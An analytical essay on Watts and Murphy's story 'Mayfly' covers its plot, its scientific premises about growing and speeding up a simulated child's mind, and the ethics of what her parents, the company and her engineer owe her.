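# "Mayfly" by Peter Watts and Derryl Murphy: a story about an artificial child and what she is owed

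## The story and its publication in 2005

"Mayfly" (2005) is a science fiction short story by two Canadian writers, Peter Watts and Derryl Murphy. Its central character is a girl with a healthy human body and no working brain. Her mind runs on a company's server and drives the body through a cable in her head. Her parents switch her off with a remote control when they cannot cope with her. They don't know that the engineer who made the mind then lets it run free in a virtual world, where it thinks far faster than any human being. Most of the story is told through this engineer's thoughts.

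Watts, born in 1958, trained as a marine biologist. His *c.v.* lists a master's thesis on porpoises in the Bay of Fundy and a 1991 doctorate from the University of British Columbia on how harbour seals haul themselves out of the water. His first story came out in 1990. By 2005 he was known for hard science fiction, which stays close to real science, chiefly through the deep-sea novels that begin with *Starfish* (1999). SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* treats these novels as the centre of his work. *Blindsight*, a finalist for the Hugo Award for best novel, followed in 2006. In August 2005 he announced on his news page, *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons* (2005), that he was starting a research post in molecular genetics at the University of Toronto, and admitted that he knew nothing about the subject. The first notices of "Mayfly", which involves simulated genes, appeared two months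 later.

Murphy was born in Nova Scotia in 1963 and began publishing in 1992. Much of his early fiction concerns a near future of pollution and ecological collapse, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Murphy, Derryl*. His first collection, *Wasps at the Speed of Sound*, came out the same year as "Mayfly", with an introduction by Watts. Murphy studied photography, worked for a time as a newspaper photographer, and told Smith, in the *Exclusive Dark Fantasy & SF bundle interview*, that he had long ago made peace with never writing full time. He also admitted to "a solid lack of faith in humanity". The poisoned country in the background of "Mayfly" would fit either man's work. Watts introduced the story to his readers in October 2005 as "coauthored by Derryl Murphy and myself", and neither seems to have said in print who wrote what.

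Edge/Tesseract Books of Calgary published "Mayfly" in *Tesseracts Nine*, an anthology of new Canadian speculative fiction edited by Nalo Hopkinson and Geoff Ryman. Gardner Dozois then chose it for the 2006 volume of his annual *Year's Best Science Fiction*. That summer it was one of seven finalists for the Aurora, the Canadian science fiction award, for short work in English. Derwin Mak's "Transubstantiation" won, and the anthology won an Aurora in another category. The award's archive, CSFFA's *1980 2012 aurora awards*, lists the story as "May Fly". Watts included it in his collection *Beyond the Rift* (2013), and the magazine *Clarkesworld* reprinted it in September 2018 with a recording by Kate Baker, *Mayfly by Peter Watts and Derryl Murphy (audio)* (2018).

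### Before the story opens

Watts and Murphy begin in the middle of a family quarrel and hold back the explanation. Part of the explanation comes out as accusations in the third of the story's five scenes, and the girl supplies the rest in the fourth.

The story is set in a future country that has polluted itself so badly that it has to hire people to clean it up. Andrew Goravec did hazardous work for a company called Terracon, where a cracked baffle plate exposed him for forty-three minutes and sixteen seconds, a figure he still knows by heart. He blames Terracon's negligence for the accident and its medical tests for missing the mutations it caused.

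Couples in this country must win a lottery before they may have a child. Andrew and his wife, Kim, waited ten years to win, and the embryo they conceived was damaged. The girl later works out that the cause was a single mutation in a gene that governs how connections form along nerve cells. The gene was active for perhaps twenty minutes, after which gene therapy would have been too late. The baby would have a perfect body but a useless brain. Terracon's lawyers offered to fund an abortion, but that would have left the Goravecs with no child at all, since nobody would give a man with Andrew's exposure a second chance.

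Litigation followed, and then a settlement out of court. Terracon spent billions on a digital mind, running on computer hardware, to replace the brain that the child would lack. Stavros Mikalaides, a Terracon engineer, modelled her genes and grew the mind from the model. The Goravecs signed waivers and had to accept permanent surveillance. At the start, a dozen engineers and twice as many lawyers worked on the case. Four years later, Terracon has contained the damage and lost interest, and Stavros is the only employee still working on it.

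The publisher's blurb for *Beyond the Rift*, reproduced on a University of York book page, describes a story in which an AI shields a gifted child from her overwhelmed parents. This is almost certainly "Mayfly", but the blurb reverses the roles. In the story, a man with a desk and a headset protects a child who runs on a computer.

### The plot

The girl is usually called Jeannie while she runs the body at the level of a four-year-old, and Jean when the same mind runs at full speed on the server.

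"Mayfly" opens with Jeannie in a nearly bare room, screaming that she hates her parents and beating on a window they have blanked out. Stavros watches through cameras from half a world away. Jeannie wants to see outside, but her mother, Kim, wants her to promise first that she won't scream at the view. Jeannie bites her own finger hard, with a look of triumph, and collapses. Kim thinks she has fainted from shock. Then she sees her husband standing against the wall with one hand in his blazer pocket and realizes that he has switched their daughter off, despite what they had agreed.

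Seconds later the same mind, now called Jean, wakes somewhere else from another nightmare, also screaming. She lives in a virtual world that she has altered so much that Stavros can barely make out what she is looking at. She knows him only as a voice, and he has never told her that she has a body. Her dreams puzzle her, because the books in her library imply that some dreams are pleasant and hers consist of red shapes and slowed-down screams. When she asks whether it was always like this, he lies and says he doesn't know. He knows that the nightmares are what she retains of her hours as Jeannie.

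The conversation that follows is affectionate and rather funny. Stavros has complained to her about "the bureaucracy", and Jean, who has never encountered one, thinks it is an animal and doubts that natural selection could have produced anything so useless. He tells her that he loves her, and she answers, "Sure, whatever that is." She starts rereading *Through the Looking-Glass*, because Alice makes her feel more ordinary. She has just told him that she wants out, which is the only request he would not grant.

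Barely ten minutes have passed in the parents' room, and the Goravecs are still fighting. Kim shouts that their daughter, Jeannie, is not a toaster. Andrew holds out the remote and invites Kim to wake Jeannie herself, but Kim can't bring herself to take it. They first switched Jeannie off before she was two. Horrified, they swore to put her to sleep only at bedtime, but they kept that promise for three months. Stavros thinks they now argue to settle whose turn it is to be at fault.

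Stavros breaks in over the speakers in the walls, and Andrew tells him to log off but can't make him do it. The history of the accident and the settlement comes out in the shouting, along with the state of the child. Jeannie injures herself, often and seriously, and neither the doctors nor Terracon can find anything wrong with her. Stavros says he might throw a tantrum too if somebody kept turning him on and off. Kim, trying to make him see how bad things are, says it is as though the girl wants them to shut her down.

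She has guessed the truth without knowing it, and Stavros sees this at once. Each time the parents switch off Jeannie's body, he frees her mind. Jeannie cannot remember the other place clearly or understand what it is, but something of it stays with her, and she has learned that she gets to go back if she hurts herself badly enough. Stavros concludes that her self-harm is his fault.

So he tries to confess through a fairy tale about a green country whose people ruined it and two workers who fell in love and wanted a child. When he reaches the point where something goes wrong with the baby, he falters, and Jean finishes the sentence for him with the medical term. She says she has been wondering when he would own up. She tells him the rest of his own story: the lawsuit, the scientist who could not build a brain and so grew one, and the daughter whose mind had to be held back to fit the slow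 world she was meant to live in. She has only just worked out the last part, that he couldn't bear to keep her slow and stopped holding her mind back whenever the body was off.

Stavros pleads that her parents do not love Jean as she really is and want a sort of pet. Jean coldly suggests that he simply wanted to see how fast she could go. When he protests that nobody should force her to act like a four-year-old, she replies that she isn't acting, because in that body she *is* four, and she is the same person in or out of it. Now she knows what the nightmares are. As they argue, the monitors signal that Andrew is waking the body. Jean panics and begs Stavros to stop it, but he can't, because the switch is physical and the Goravecs control it. As the body wakes, software that Stavros himself installed after her birth reduces her mind to fit it.

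Jeannie opens her eyes and, before either parent reaches her, tears loose the cable that joins her to the server. The body dies in about twenty seconds. Watts and Murphy change her name mid-sentence, so that Kim calls out to Jeannie but Jean breaks free. The change fits what Jean had just told Stavros about being one person. Stavros notes that neither parent tried to stop her. Shock would explain this, but he also wonders whether they had all the time they needed.

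His instruments show that Jean is back on the server, but she does not speak to him, and he can't tell if she is angry or catatonic. He cuts the link to the room and leaves the cleanup to somebody local. He is worried about money. Terracon has met its legal obligations, a mind like Jean's is expensive to run, and once word gets out the company will want its processors back. So he feeds the animal that Jean never believed in. He files an incident report with two contradictory facts and three compulsory fields left blank. In a week or two it will come back with a demand for clarification, and he will do the same again.

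He doesn't need to keep this up for long. With no body to slow her down and a larger share of the machine, Jean could experience a hundred and fifty years of life in a month or two, during which he would have to reject between two and eight forms. At the end of that time she will age and die as people do, because Stavros modelled her on a human child down to the wear in her chromosomes.

This is also the source of the title, a word that never appears in the story. Adult mayflies live for a few hours or at most a few days. Jean's life would seem about as brief to Terracon's clerks, though she would experience it as longer than any human life has ever been.

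### Stavros as the point of view

Watts and Murphy write in the third person but limit nearly all of the story to what Stavros can see on his cameras, read off his instruments or think. He is never in a room with any of the other characters. The reader hears Jean only when she is talking to him, and sees the Goravecs only while he is spying on them, during what may be the worst hour of their lives.

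The contempt for the parents is therefore his. He decides on the first page that they don't deserve her, and near the end that they aren't fit to raise a hamster. He has a stake in thinking so, because he regards the girl as at least as much his child as theirs. He calls her "my little girl" in his thoughts and congratulates himself on knowing what a good parent would do. Andrew objects that it is easy to lecture from an insulated office on the other side of the world, and he has a point, since the Goravecs are the ones who have to deal with a child who keeps injuring herself. Kim says that they really do love her. The story doesn't show her thoughts or Andrew's, so readers can't be sure whether that is true.

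Jean's judgment of her parents is weaker evidence than it seems. She cries out that they only use her, and she does dimly remember life in the body. But she says this moments after Stavros has told her that they want a pet to pretend with, and he is the only person she has ever knowingly spoken to.

He is not much more reliable about himself. When Jean accuses him of freeing her to see what she could do "with her throttle wide open on the straightaway", he is appalled and denies it. After the body is dead and the false report has been submitted, he smiles and thinks the same phrase, almost word for word, to describe what he is about to do, and hopes only that he can keep her in sight.

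## How the child's mind is grown, housed and slowed down

Nobody in "Mayfly" knows how to build a human brain, so Stavros simulates the genes that build one. He reasons that genes are much easier to fake than a brain, since DNA has only four letters. He writes out the child's genes as data, starts a virtual embryo from them, and lets it develop on a server until it has a brain that can wake up and look around. Jean says nobody had conceived a child in a computer before.

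Growing the brain from the Goravecs' own genes also gives them a better claim to the child, because it makes her their daughter by descent and in law, whereas a brain that engineers had assembled from parts would be somebody new. A single wrong letter in the genes had ruined the biological brain, so Stavros presumably corrected only that letter, though Watts and Murphy don't say so.

Real researchers who want to put a brain on a computer mostly plan to copy an existing one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a particular brain through the same internal causes. To make one, researchers would record the living brain at work, then preserve it, slice it and trace its connections, which destroys it. The Goravecs could not have used this method, because their child never had a working brain to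 record. Since Jean has no original to match, she isn't an emulation by this definition.

The four letters are the easy part of Stavros's shortcut. A gene does nothing until a cell reads it. In an embryo the cells also divide, move about and signal to their neighbours, and he would have to simulate all of the enormous number of such events that shape the brain. Biologists have modelled whole cells in some detail, but the best-known cases are bacteria with about five hundred genes. A human has about twenty thousand, and nobody has come close to growing even a worm's nervous system from a simulated genome.

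Copying is further along, though only in very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count complete wiring diagrams for a nematode worm and the adult fruit fly, with one for larval zebrafish in progress. They estimate that the cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 to about $100. At that price, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, far more than the billions that Terracon spent. Researchers have run simulations nearly the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but with much simplified neurons. No one has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain, so researchers have little to check a model against.

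Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned a scan of one adult fruit fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons and connected it to a simulated body. Without any training, the simulated fly walked round obstacles to 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, it reached 18%. The scan also left things out. In a group of cells that encodes smells, 68% responded to an odour, against 5 to 10% in a living fly. The command to jump never reached the leg until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. Wiring alone can therefore produce some behaviour in a model, but this wiring came from a fly that had already grown up.

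### The cable and the room

Jean's mind stays on the server where it grew. An optical fibre runs from there to the girl's head, because radio can't carry enough data to operate a human body. Stavros keeps telling the Goravecs that she will go portable as soon as the technology and her own development allow. He knows this is almost a lie, since Terracon has stopped putting serious money into the research.

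The fibre carries commands to the muscles, and the system produces sensations directly in the mind's visual cortex and its pathways for hearing and touch. Many of these sensations are false. Jeannie can see and feel objects that are not there, so her room has to be nearly empty or she would collide with real ones. It has a cot, a window and a control panel on the wall. Kim and Andrew presumably see bare floor where their daughter sees objects.

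Stavros is right that this takes a lot of signals in both directions, because a body needs feedback from its senses as well as commands. When Minnick and colleagues replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, the fly reached only 2% of the odour sources.

The remote control breaks the link between mind and body, but Stavros can still hear the body breathing on its cot. Either what there is of the biological brain or the hardware in her head must be keeping the lungs going, but Watts and Murphy don't say which.

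To wake the body again with a four-year-old's mind, Stavros's software has to slow Jean's mind down and also remove most of it. Jean puts the loss at ninety-nine per cent. Slowing alone would leave her with the same thoughts and very long pauses between them. The software removes the rest with macros, short automatic routines that the waking body triggers.

Oddly, the change in the other direction also involves pruning. As Jean comes up to speed, Stavros watches her neural networks discard trillions of redundant connections, and each operation then takes less current. This is reasonable enough, since real children also lose connections as their brains mature. It is harder to see where the other ninety-nine per cent of Jean goes while Jeannie is awake, though it must be stored somewhere, because Jean comes back with her memories and vocabulary intact.

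### How fast Jean runs

Watts and Murphy give two very different figures for Jean's speed. At the end of the story, Stavros expects her to live 150 years in a month or two, which is 900 to 1,800 times faster than ordinary time. A little earlier, Jean tells him that everything in her parents' world happens "a billion times slower" than in hers.

| Jean's speed | Ten minutes switched off | One week's wait for the report | 150 years of life |
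|---|---|---|---|
| 900 times | 6 days | 17 years | 2 months |
| 1,800 times | 12 days | 35 years | 1 month |
| 1 billion times | 19,000 years | 19 million years | 5 seconds |

The figure of a billion doesn't fit the plot, because at that speed Jean would die of old age before Stavros finished a sentence. The phrase is best read as an exaggeration by someone angry with him. The smaller figures do fit the ending and its faulty report. At the higher of those speeds, Jean would live through 69 years during a two-week delay.

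Even 900 times ordinary speed is too fast to fit the rest of the story. A five-second remark by Stavros would last an hour and a quarter for Jean, yet the two of them chat and interrupt each other at an ordinary pace. And if her parents have switched her off for ten hours every night since she was two, and Stavros has released her each time, she would have had about 7,300 hours of freedom by now. At 900 times ordinary speed that comes to 750 years, so she would have died long ago.

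Watts and Murphy leave themselves a way out of this, because Stavros doesn't decide to give Jean a larger share of the processor until the last page. Before that, she runs faster than ordinary time by an amount they never state. If the assumption about bedtime is right, her speed would have to average less than 180 times ordinary time, and probably much less, since she doesn't come across as an old woman.

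Present-day hardware can only just simulate an insect's brain in real time. According to *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026), ordinary software simulates a fly's brain 4.4 to 14 times slower than life. Twelve of Intel's specialized Loihi 2 chips have run from 18 times faster than life to almost 6 times slower, depending on how active the brain is. Ye fitted a fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons, onto a single cheap chip, which simulates a tenth of a second of the fly's activity in about 0.087 seconds. A human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons. Electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, so a fast artificial mind is not an absurd idea, but Terracon's server would have to be vastly larger and much faster than these machines.

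Jean ages according to the time she experiences, not calendar time. Her synapses wear out, and so do her telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes, which in real cells shorten with each division. Raising her speed therefore fits the same lifespan into fewer weeks, before anyone at Terracon can end it, but doesn't lengthen it. It is less clear whether she has to age at all. Stavros thinks that half a dozen adjustments could take away her fear after a nightmare. Somebody with that much control could presumably stop her telomeres from shortening, but this doesn't seem to occur to him.

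### Kittens, chicks and Jean's eyesight

Jean's virtual world began as an ordinary one, with years' worth of realistic scenery stored on the server, accurate down to the dust motes. She edited it until she could turn a forest glade into a Roman coliseum by thinking about it. Stavros wonders what this has done to her sight, since her vertical lines can dissolve into circles whenever she likes. He reasons that if a newborn sees no vertical lines until its brain has settled, whole groups of cells in its retina will be "aborted for lack of demand", and the child will be blind to tree trunks and telephone poles for life.

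Colin Blakemore and G. F. Cooper did something very like this to kittens in 1970. *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning* (Blakemore and Mitchell, 1973) describes the experiment. Two kittens lived in the dark except for a few hours a day, which they spent inside cylinders lined with black and white stripes, all running in one direction. By the age of five months, each had seen nearly 300 hours of stripes. The experimenters then recorded from the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles signals from the eyes. Most cells there respond to an edge at one particular angle, and a normal cat has equal numbers of cells for every angle. In these two cats, no cell responded to lines at right angles to the stripes.

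The kittens' behaviour matched this. In *Line Detectors, Lion Detectors, and the Critical Period* (1974), Pettigrew describes an experimenter waving a stick at two such kittens, one from a cylinder with vertical stripes and one from a cylinder with horizontal stripes. When the stick was upright, the first kitten came forward to play with it while the other looked about vacantly. When the experimenter turned the stick on its side, the kittens swapped roles.

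So Stavros names the wrong organ. Retinas contain cells that respond most to lines at a certain angle, and *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates*, a 2018 review, includes cats among the animals that have them. But experience doesn't seem to change these cells. In *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*, Vita, Orsi and colleagues (2024) found them arranged almost identically in mice raised in normal cages and mice raised in the dark. Rabbits do much of this processing in the eye, and Pettigrew notes that rearing them among stripes has no effect on their cortex. The mistake doesn't harm the story, because Terracon's system feeds images straight into Jean's visual cortex, which is where the kittens changed.

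"Aborted" is wrong as well. Blakemore and Mitchell found no silent patches of cortex and no sign that unused cells had degenerated. The cells had switched to responding to the angle the kittens could see.

Other laboratories had trouble getting such a dramatic result. Tanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex*, recount that Stryker and Sherk repeated the experiment in 1975 and could not reproduce the result with statistical significance. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, attribute the disagreements to differences in equipment and in the kittens' ages, and suspect that some early experimenters sampled too few cells. They conclude that the effect is real, with a disproportionate share of the cortex responding to the angle the animal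 has seen, but that smaller numbers of cells usually still respond to other angles.

Goggles give a stronger effect than cylinders because a kitten can wear them all day. Sasaki, Kimura and colleagues (2015), in *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*, fitted kittens at about three weeks old with lenses that let through only vertical patterns. In one animal, 69% of the mapped cortex was devoted to angles close to vertical, compared with about a quarter normally. Of 147 cells recorded across three cats, 102 preferred vertical lines, but 27 still preferred horizontal ones, so the cats were far from totally blind to lines they had hardly ever seen.

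Stavros has a better case that the damage is permanent, at least in people. Pettigrew describes adults whose astigmatism had blurred lines at one angle throughout early childhood. Even with perfect glasses, they saw those lines poorly, because by then the defect was in the brain.

The timing of all this is good news for Jean. According to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development*, a 2018 review, cells in the cortex of cats and ferrets already prefer particular angles when the eyes first open, and experience then adjusts them for a short time. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* (Tanaka, Tani and colleagues, 2009) reports that two weeks of wearing goggles shifted these preferences markedly in kittens that started at 16 to 30 days old. In kittens that started after day 50, the angle they saw ended up with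 less cortex than usual. Jean had realistic scenery to begin with, and she has spent much of her life as Jeannie, in a room where the walls stay put. Her vision may well have settled before she learned to melt things.

Stavros assumes that the child's strange upbringing has only added to what she can see, and thinks of ordinary people as blind by comparison. Experiments on kittens suggest that it would also have weakened some of her ordinary vision. Sasaki's cats had sharper than normal tuning for vertical lines and vaguer tuning for everything else. Pettigrew and his colleagues raised kittens inside a black sphere with pinpricks of light, and found many cells that responded to tiny spots and none that responded normally to lines. A brain that grew up among dissolving shapes might become very good at seeing them and rather poor at seeing ordinary objects such as furniture.

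Chicks provide a closer comparison, because experimenters have raised them in virtual worlds that break the rules of physics. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, showed newly hatched chicks an object that went behind one screen and always came out from behind another. After thousands of these disappearances, the chicks still looked for it behind the first screen, just as chicks from a normal virtual world did. Each group had only four birds, but all of them behaved this way. Apparently chicks hatch expecting objects to persist, and violations they can't see happening don't change that expectation. But Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks that grew up watching objects move in visible jerks were worse at keeping track of hidden ones.

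Jean's forests change in plain view, which is the kind of change that does harm. She causes the changes herself, and no one has tested whether that makes a difference. Causing them would make them predictable, but the trick with the screens was perfectly predictable too, and the chicks never learned it. Jeannie moves around her real room quickly and accurately, so she can evidently cope with solid objects. But Jean complains to Stavros that none of the words she learns in the library ever quite fit anything, which is about what one would expect if nothing around her stays the same long enough to need a name.

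## What the parents, the company and the engineer owe her

Watts and Murphy leave little doubt that Jean suffers. When she wakes from a nightmare, Stavros's instruments show quick breathing, a racing pulse and simulated stress hormones beyond the top of the scale. She dreads bedtime, and when she learns that her parents are about to wake the body, she begs Stavros to stop them. Nobody programmed her to plead. Stavros grew her brain from human genes, and if the simulation is accurate, fear hurts her for the same reasons it hurts other children.

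*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) discusses what gives a being moral status, which means that others can wrong it. The paper considers sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, and sapience, which includes self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. Jean has both. Jeannie may not have much sapience, but neither do human infants, and sentience alone makes it wrong to hurt a mouse without a strong reason.

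Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference that one runs on silicon and the other on carbon, just as skin colour makes no moral difference. They say the same about how each being came to exist. The principle doesn't answer the objection that a computer might copy everything a child does and feel nothing, since it applies only if the experiences are the same. Watts and Murphy assume that they are. Andrew comes closest to doubting it when he answers Kim's cry that Jeannie is their child with a flat "Is she."

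The philosophers imagine a case close to the Goravecs' own, in which a procedure makes a fetus develop without a brain. Such a child would have a different status from other children only because it had no mind, not because of what somebody had done to it. By this reasoning, the Goravecs' baby had little claim on anyone until Stavros connected it, and nearly everything that gives the girl a claim now is on Terracon's server.

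### Whether Terracon may shut her down

The girl is legally the Goravecs' daughter. Stavros assumes that once the body is dead, Terracon can treat the rest of her as a program that takes up processor space. He may be right, because her legal standing depends on her descent from two people, not on any general rule about machines. (Idaho and Utah already rule out legal personhood for AI, according to a comment posted under *The Stakes of AI Moral Status*.) But he never checks whether a court would still regard her as the Goravecs' daughter. If it would, Kim and Andrew are the people best placed to protect her, and he cuts the link to their room without telling them that she is still running.

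Terracon has a case. It injured Andrew and made amends with billions and a child nobody else could have given him. The settlement was for a daughter who could live with her parents, which is no longer possible. She would never have existed without the company's money.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) reply to this kind of argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine someone who builds a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years the owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare this with a couple, Ana and Vijay, who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. The boy has had a happy life, and his parents would never have had him if they had known they would have to keep paying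 for him, but neither fact excuses the killing. Schwitzgebel and Garza think people who create a mind owe it more than they owe a stranger, roughly as parents owe more to their children.

MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) objects that people favour their children because of hormones and instinct, not principle. This may explain where parental feeling comes from, but it would be just as wrong for Ana and Vijay to feel nothing for the boy. The article's better point is that people sympathize with things that have expressive faces and four limbs. Jeannie had a face but Jean doesn't, and even Stavros looks at a baby picture of her while he works out how to save her.

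Cost is a harder objection. Jean needs far more than $10 a month, and even parents don't have to spend everything they have. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) asks creators only to make "fair provisions" for their offspring. Fair provisions might mean running Jean slowly, so that she takes up less of the machine at any one time, but it is hard to see how they could include deleting her.

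It is less clear whether Terracon should have made her at all. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that would apply to machines, so nobody can calculate how much suffering such research might cause. The suffering could be enormous and irreversible, and he thinks it is wrong to take that risk.

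Krzanowski, in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, objects that this argument rests on a category error. If the error is crediting designed machines with the drives of living things, the objection doesn't help Terracon, because Jean's drives come from the same genes as any child's. Terracon could argue more plausibly that every couple who conceive a child risk its suffering, and that Metzinger worries mostly about vast numbers of minds. But couples can judge the risk by how billions of other children have turned out, whereas Terracon, according to Kim, told the Goravecs that the brain would mature normally before anyone had grown one this way.

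### Switching her off and waking her up

The parents have a better defence than Stavros allows. Jeannie injures herself badly, the doctors can't explain it, and the remote stops her at once. As far as Kim and Andrew know, she then feels nothing until they wake her. Doctors sedate patients who are a danger to themselves, and few people call that cruel. But Kim and Andrew also use the remote to protect themselves when they are frightened or worn out, despite what they once promised about bedtime.

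Even so, switching her off does her little direct harm, because Stavros releases her. They harm her when they wake her, though they presumably think of that as the kind part. Stavros has made sure they don't know about Jean, so they can't see this.

His software cuts her mind down each time so that she can live among people who move and speak at ordinary speed. That purpose is reasonable enough, and she would have lost nothing if Terracon had only ever run her at that speed. But the software takes away most of a mind that has already grown, which is like giving an adult dementia for the afternoon so that she will fit in at nursery school. Nobody would excuse that on the grounds that the effect wears off.

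Metzinger's account of suffering suggests that the cut may leave the worst of her experience intact. He thinks a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious sense of itself, is in a state it wants to end, and experiences that state as real, with no way to stand back from it. It doesn't need to be highly intelligent. Jeannie can lose ninety-nine per cent of Jean and still meet all these conditions, without the understanding that might have helped her bear her suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) restates part of his view, that a being may suffer when it can't act on its dislike of the state it is in. The only way Jeannie has found to act on hers is to hurt herself until somebody switches her off.

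### What Stavros does in secret

Stavros could make Jean happy after a nightmare with half a dozen adjustments. He refuses because they would turn her into someone else, and because he believes a good parent knows when suffering is necessary for growth. His view has some merit, because parents who could edit their children's moods would probably do it too often. In *What If They Need To Suffer?*, Metzinger (2015) suggests that human beings think so efficiently because they suffer so much, though he leaves open whether other kinds of mind would need to suffer too.

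But Jean isn't growing through her nightmares, because she can't learn anything from them while Stavros pretends not to know where they come from. He is also in a poor position to object to editing her, since his own macros remove most of her whenever the body wakes. Even if that removal is temporary, a sedative would be temporary too, and he could have offered her something similar and let her choose.

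He never explains why he hides her origin. Perhaps he thinks telling her would only make her dread a body she can't escape, and events partly support this, since the body is dead within minutes of their conversation. But the Jean he lies to is no longer a small child. She works out her own birth defect down to the type of mutation. Adoptive parents might reasonably put off a difficult conversation with a four-year-old, but they would have less excuse with someone who can do that.

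Stavros probably did more damage by keeping the secret from the Goravecs. They had doctors looking for the cause of their daughter's injuries, and he insisted that nothing was wrong with her mind. Only he knew that she spent her time away from the body in a world with no walls or ceilings. He hadn't yet connected this to her injuries, but any competent doctor would have wanted to know about it.

The engineer defends letting her run free by saying that she should develop at her own pace. But a mind on a computer has no pace of its own, because an engineer sets its clock speed. At ordinary speed, Jean could have had a childhood of ordinary length. Holding her back became a loss only after he had let her out. By the time the story opens, he can't stop releasing her without shutting away a mind that already exists, and he can't continue without giving Jeannie a reason to hurt herself.

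Schwitzgebel describes this kind of trap in *Our Moral Duties to Artificial* (2015). Creators can easily put an artificial mind in a situation, or give it a mental structure, that they have a duty to correct but can't correct without committing some other wrong. He thinks they have a special obligation to fix the problem because they helped cause it. For Stavros, that would have meant telling the Goravecs about Jean, and Jean about the Goravecs, before anyone woke the body again.

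How bad the arrangement was for her depends partly on how one counts time. If she spends fourteen hours a day in the body and the other ten running free at 100 times ordinary speed, she experiences 1,000 hours of freedom for every fourteen as Jeannie. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length is what counts. On that view her misery takes up less than 2% of her life, though by the clock it takes up more than half.

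The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues against counting subjective time. One theory is that time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up compared with outside events, as people report after car crashes. But a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer gets more thinking done while it lasts. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a faster mind has more of them per second. Mogensen finds no good general reason why more frames should make a pain worse, unless the extra frames fill blank gaps between the others, so that the pain takes up more time by the clock.

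Many people resist this because of cases much like Jean's. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record the brain activity of a woman called Simone from birth to death. Engineers replay the recording as a conscious simulation, in less than an hour on some runs and over decades on others. Each copy has exactly the same experiences, so it seems odd to say that the slower ones get more out of life. Mogensen replies by imagining two very simple minds that feel nothing but a constant pain, one for a second and the other for two. Neither mind could tell at any moment which of the two it was, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

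This shows that two experiences can seem the same from the inside and still differ in how bad they are. But it matters why the second pain lasts longer. If the second mind is just the first one running at half speed, it is not obviously worse off, and Jean's case is more like this one.

### Whether Jean and Jeannie are one person

When Jeannie tears out the cable, it is unclear whether anybody dies. Jean has just told Stavros that he can run her fast or slow but "it's *me* both times". If she is right, she has lost one of her two lives and survived in the other. Stavros thinks of it as a suicide when he considers Terracon's legal position, but the comparison is weak because a human being who dies can't go on living on a server.

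There is some evidence for Jean's claim, since the same simulated brain produces both minds and the wish to get away persists after the cut. Their memories support it less well, because Jean remembers being Jeannie as a bad dream and Jeannie can hardly remember Jean at all. Jean doesn't keep to the claim for long either. Within a few sentences she calls Jeannie "she" and stupid, and soon she says that she doesn't belong in that body. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a computer copy of someone's brain would be the same person as the original, and leave the question open. Their case is arguably easier, since the copy would have the original's memories and personality.

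If Jean and Jeannie are one person, Jean might be entitled to decide for both, much as people leave instructions for their medical care in case they develop dementia. A common worry about such instructions is that the later patient may be content with a life her earlier self dreaded, but Jean and Jeannie both want to leave. Jean never gets to decide, though. The last thing she does at full speed is beg Stavros to stop her parents, and then Jeannie acts, with the judgment of a four-year-old. Nobody should leave a choice like that to a small child. Jean might well have chosen to give up the body if anyone had asked her, and the Goravecs could have let her do so painlessly by not switching it on again.

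If they are two people, what happens is much worse. In that case, Jeannie was a little girl who, as Kim remembers, used to enjoy looking out of the window, and she died so that somebody else could be free.

Jean's claim also counts against Stavros's view that the fast mind is the real Jean and Jeannie is a stunted half of her. If there is only one girl, the Goravecs were raising their actual daughter, and any love they felt for Jeannie was love for Jean, whether or not they knew how clever she was.

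### The plan for the rest of her life

Stavros has a good excuse for acting quickly at the end. Terracon will want its processors back, and Jean isn't speaking to him. Doctors treat unconscious patients without waiting for consent, and she made it very clear that she wanted to be out of the body. If he does nothing, she may have only weeks to live at her present speed. His plan gives her a longer life than any human has had.

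But an emergency excuses only what can't wait. His faulty report gives him a week or two, and he could use a day of it to try to get an answer from her. He doesn't know what state she is in. If she is catatonic, as he fears, running her faster could make that last a very long time for her. He promises himself that she will never have another nightmare, although she has just been through the worst experience of her life.

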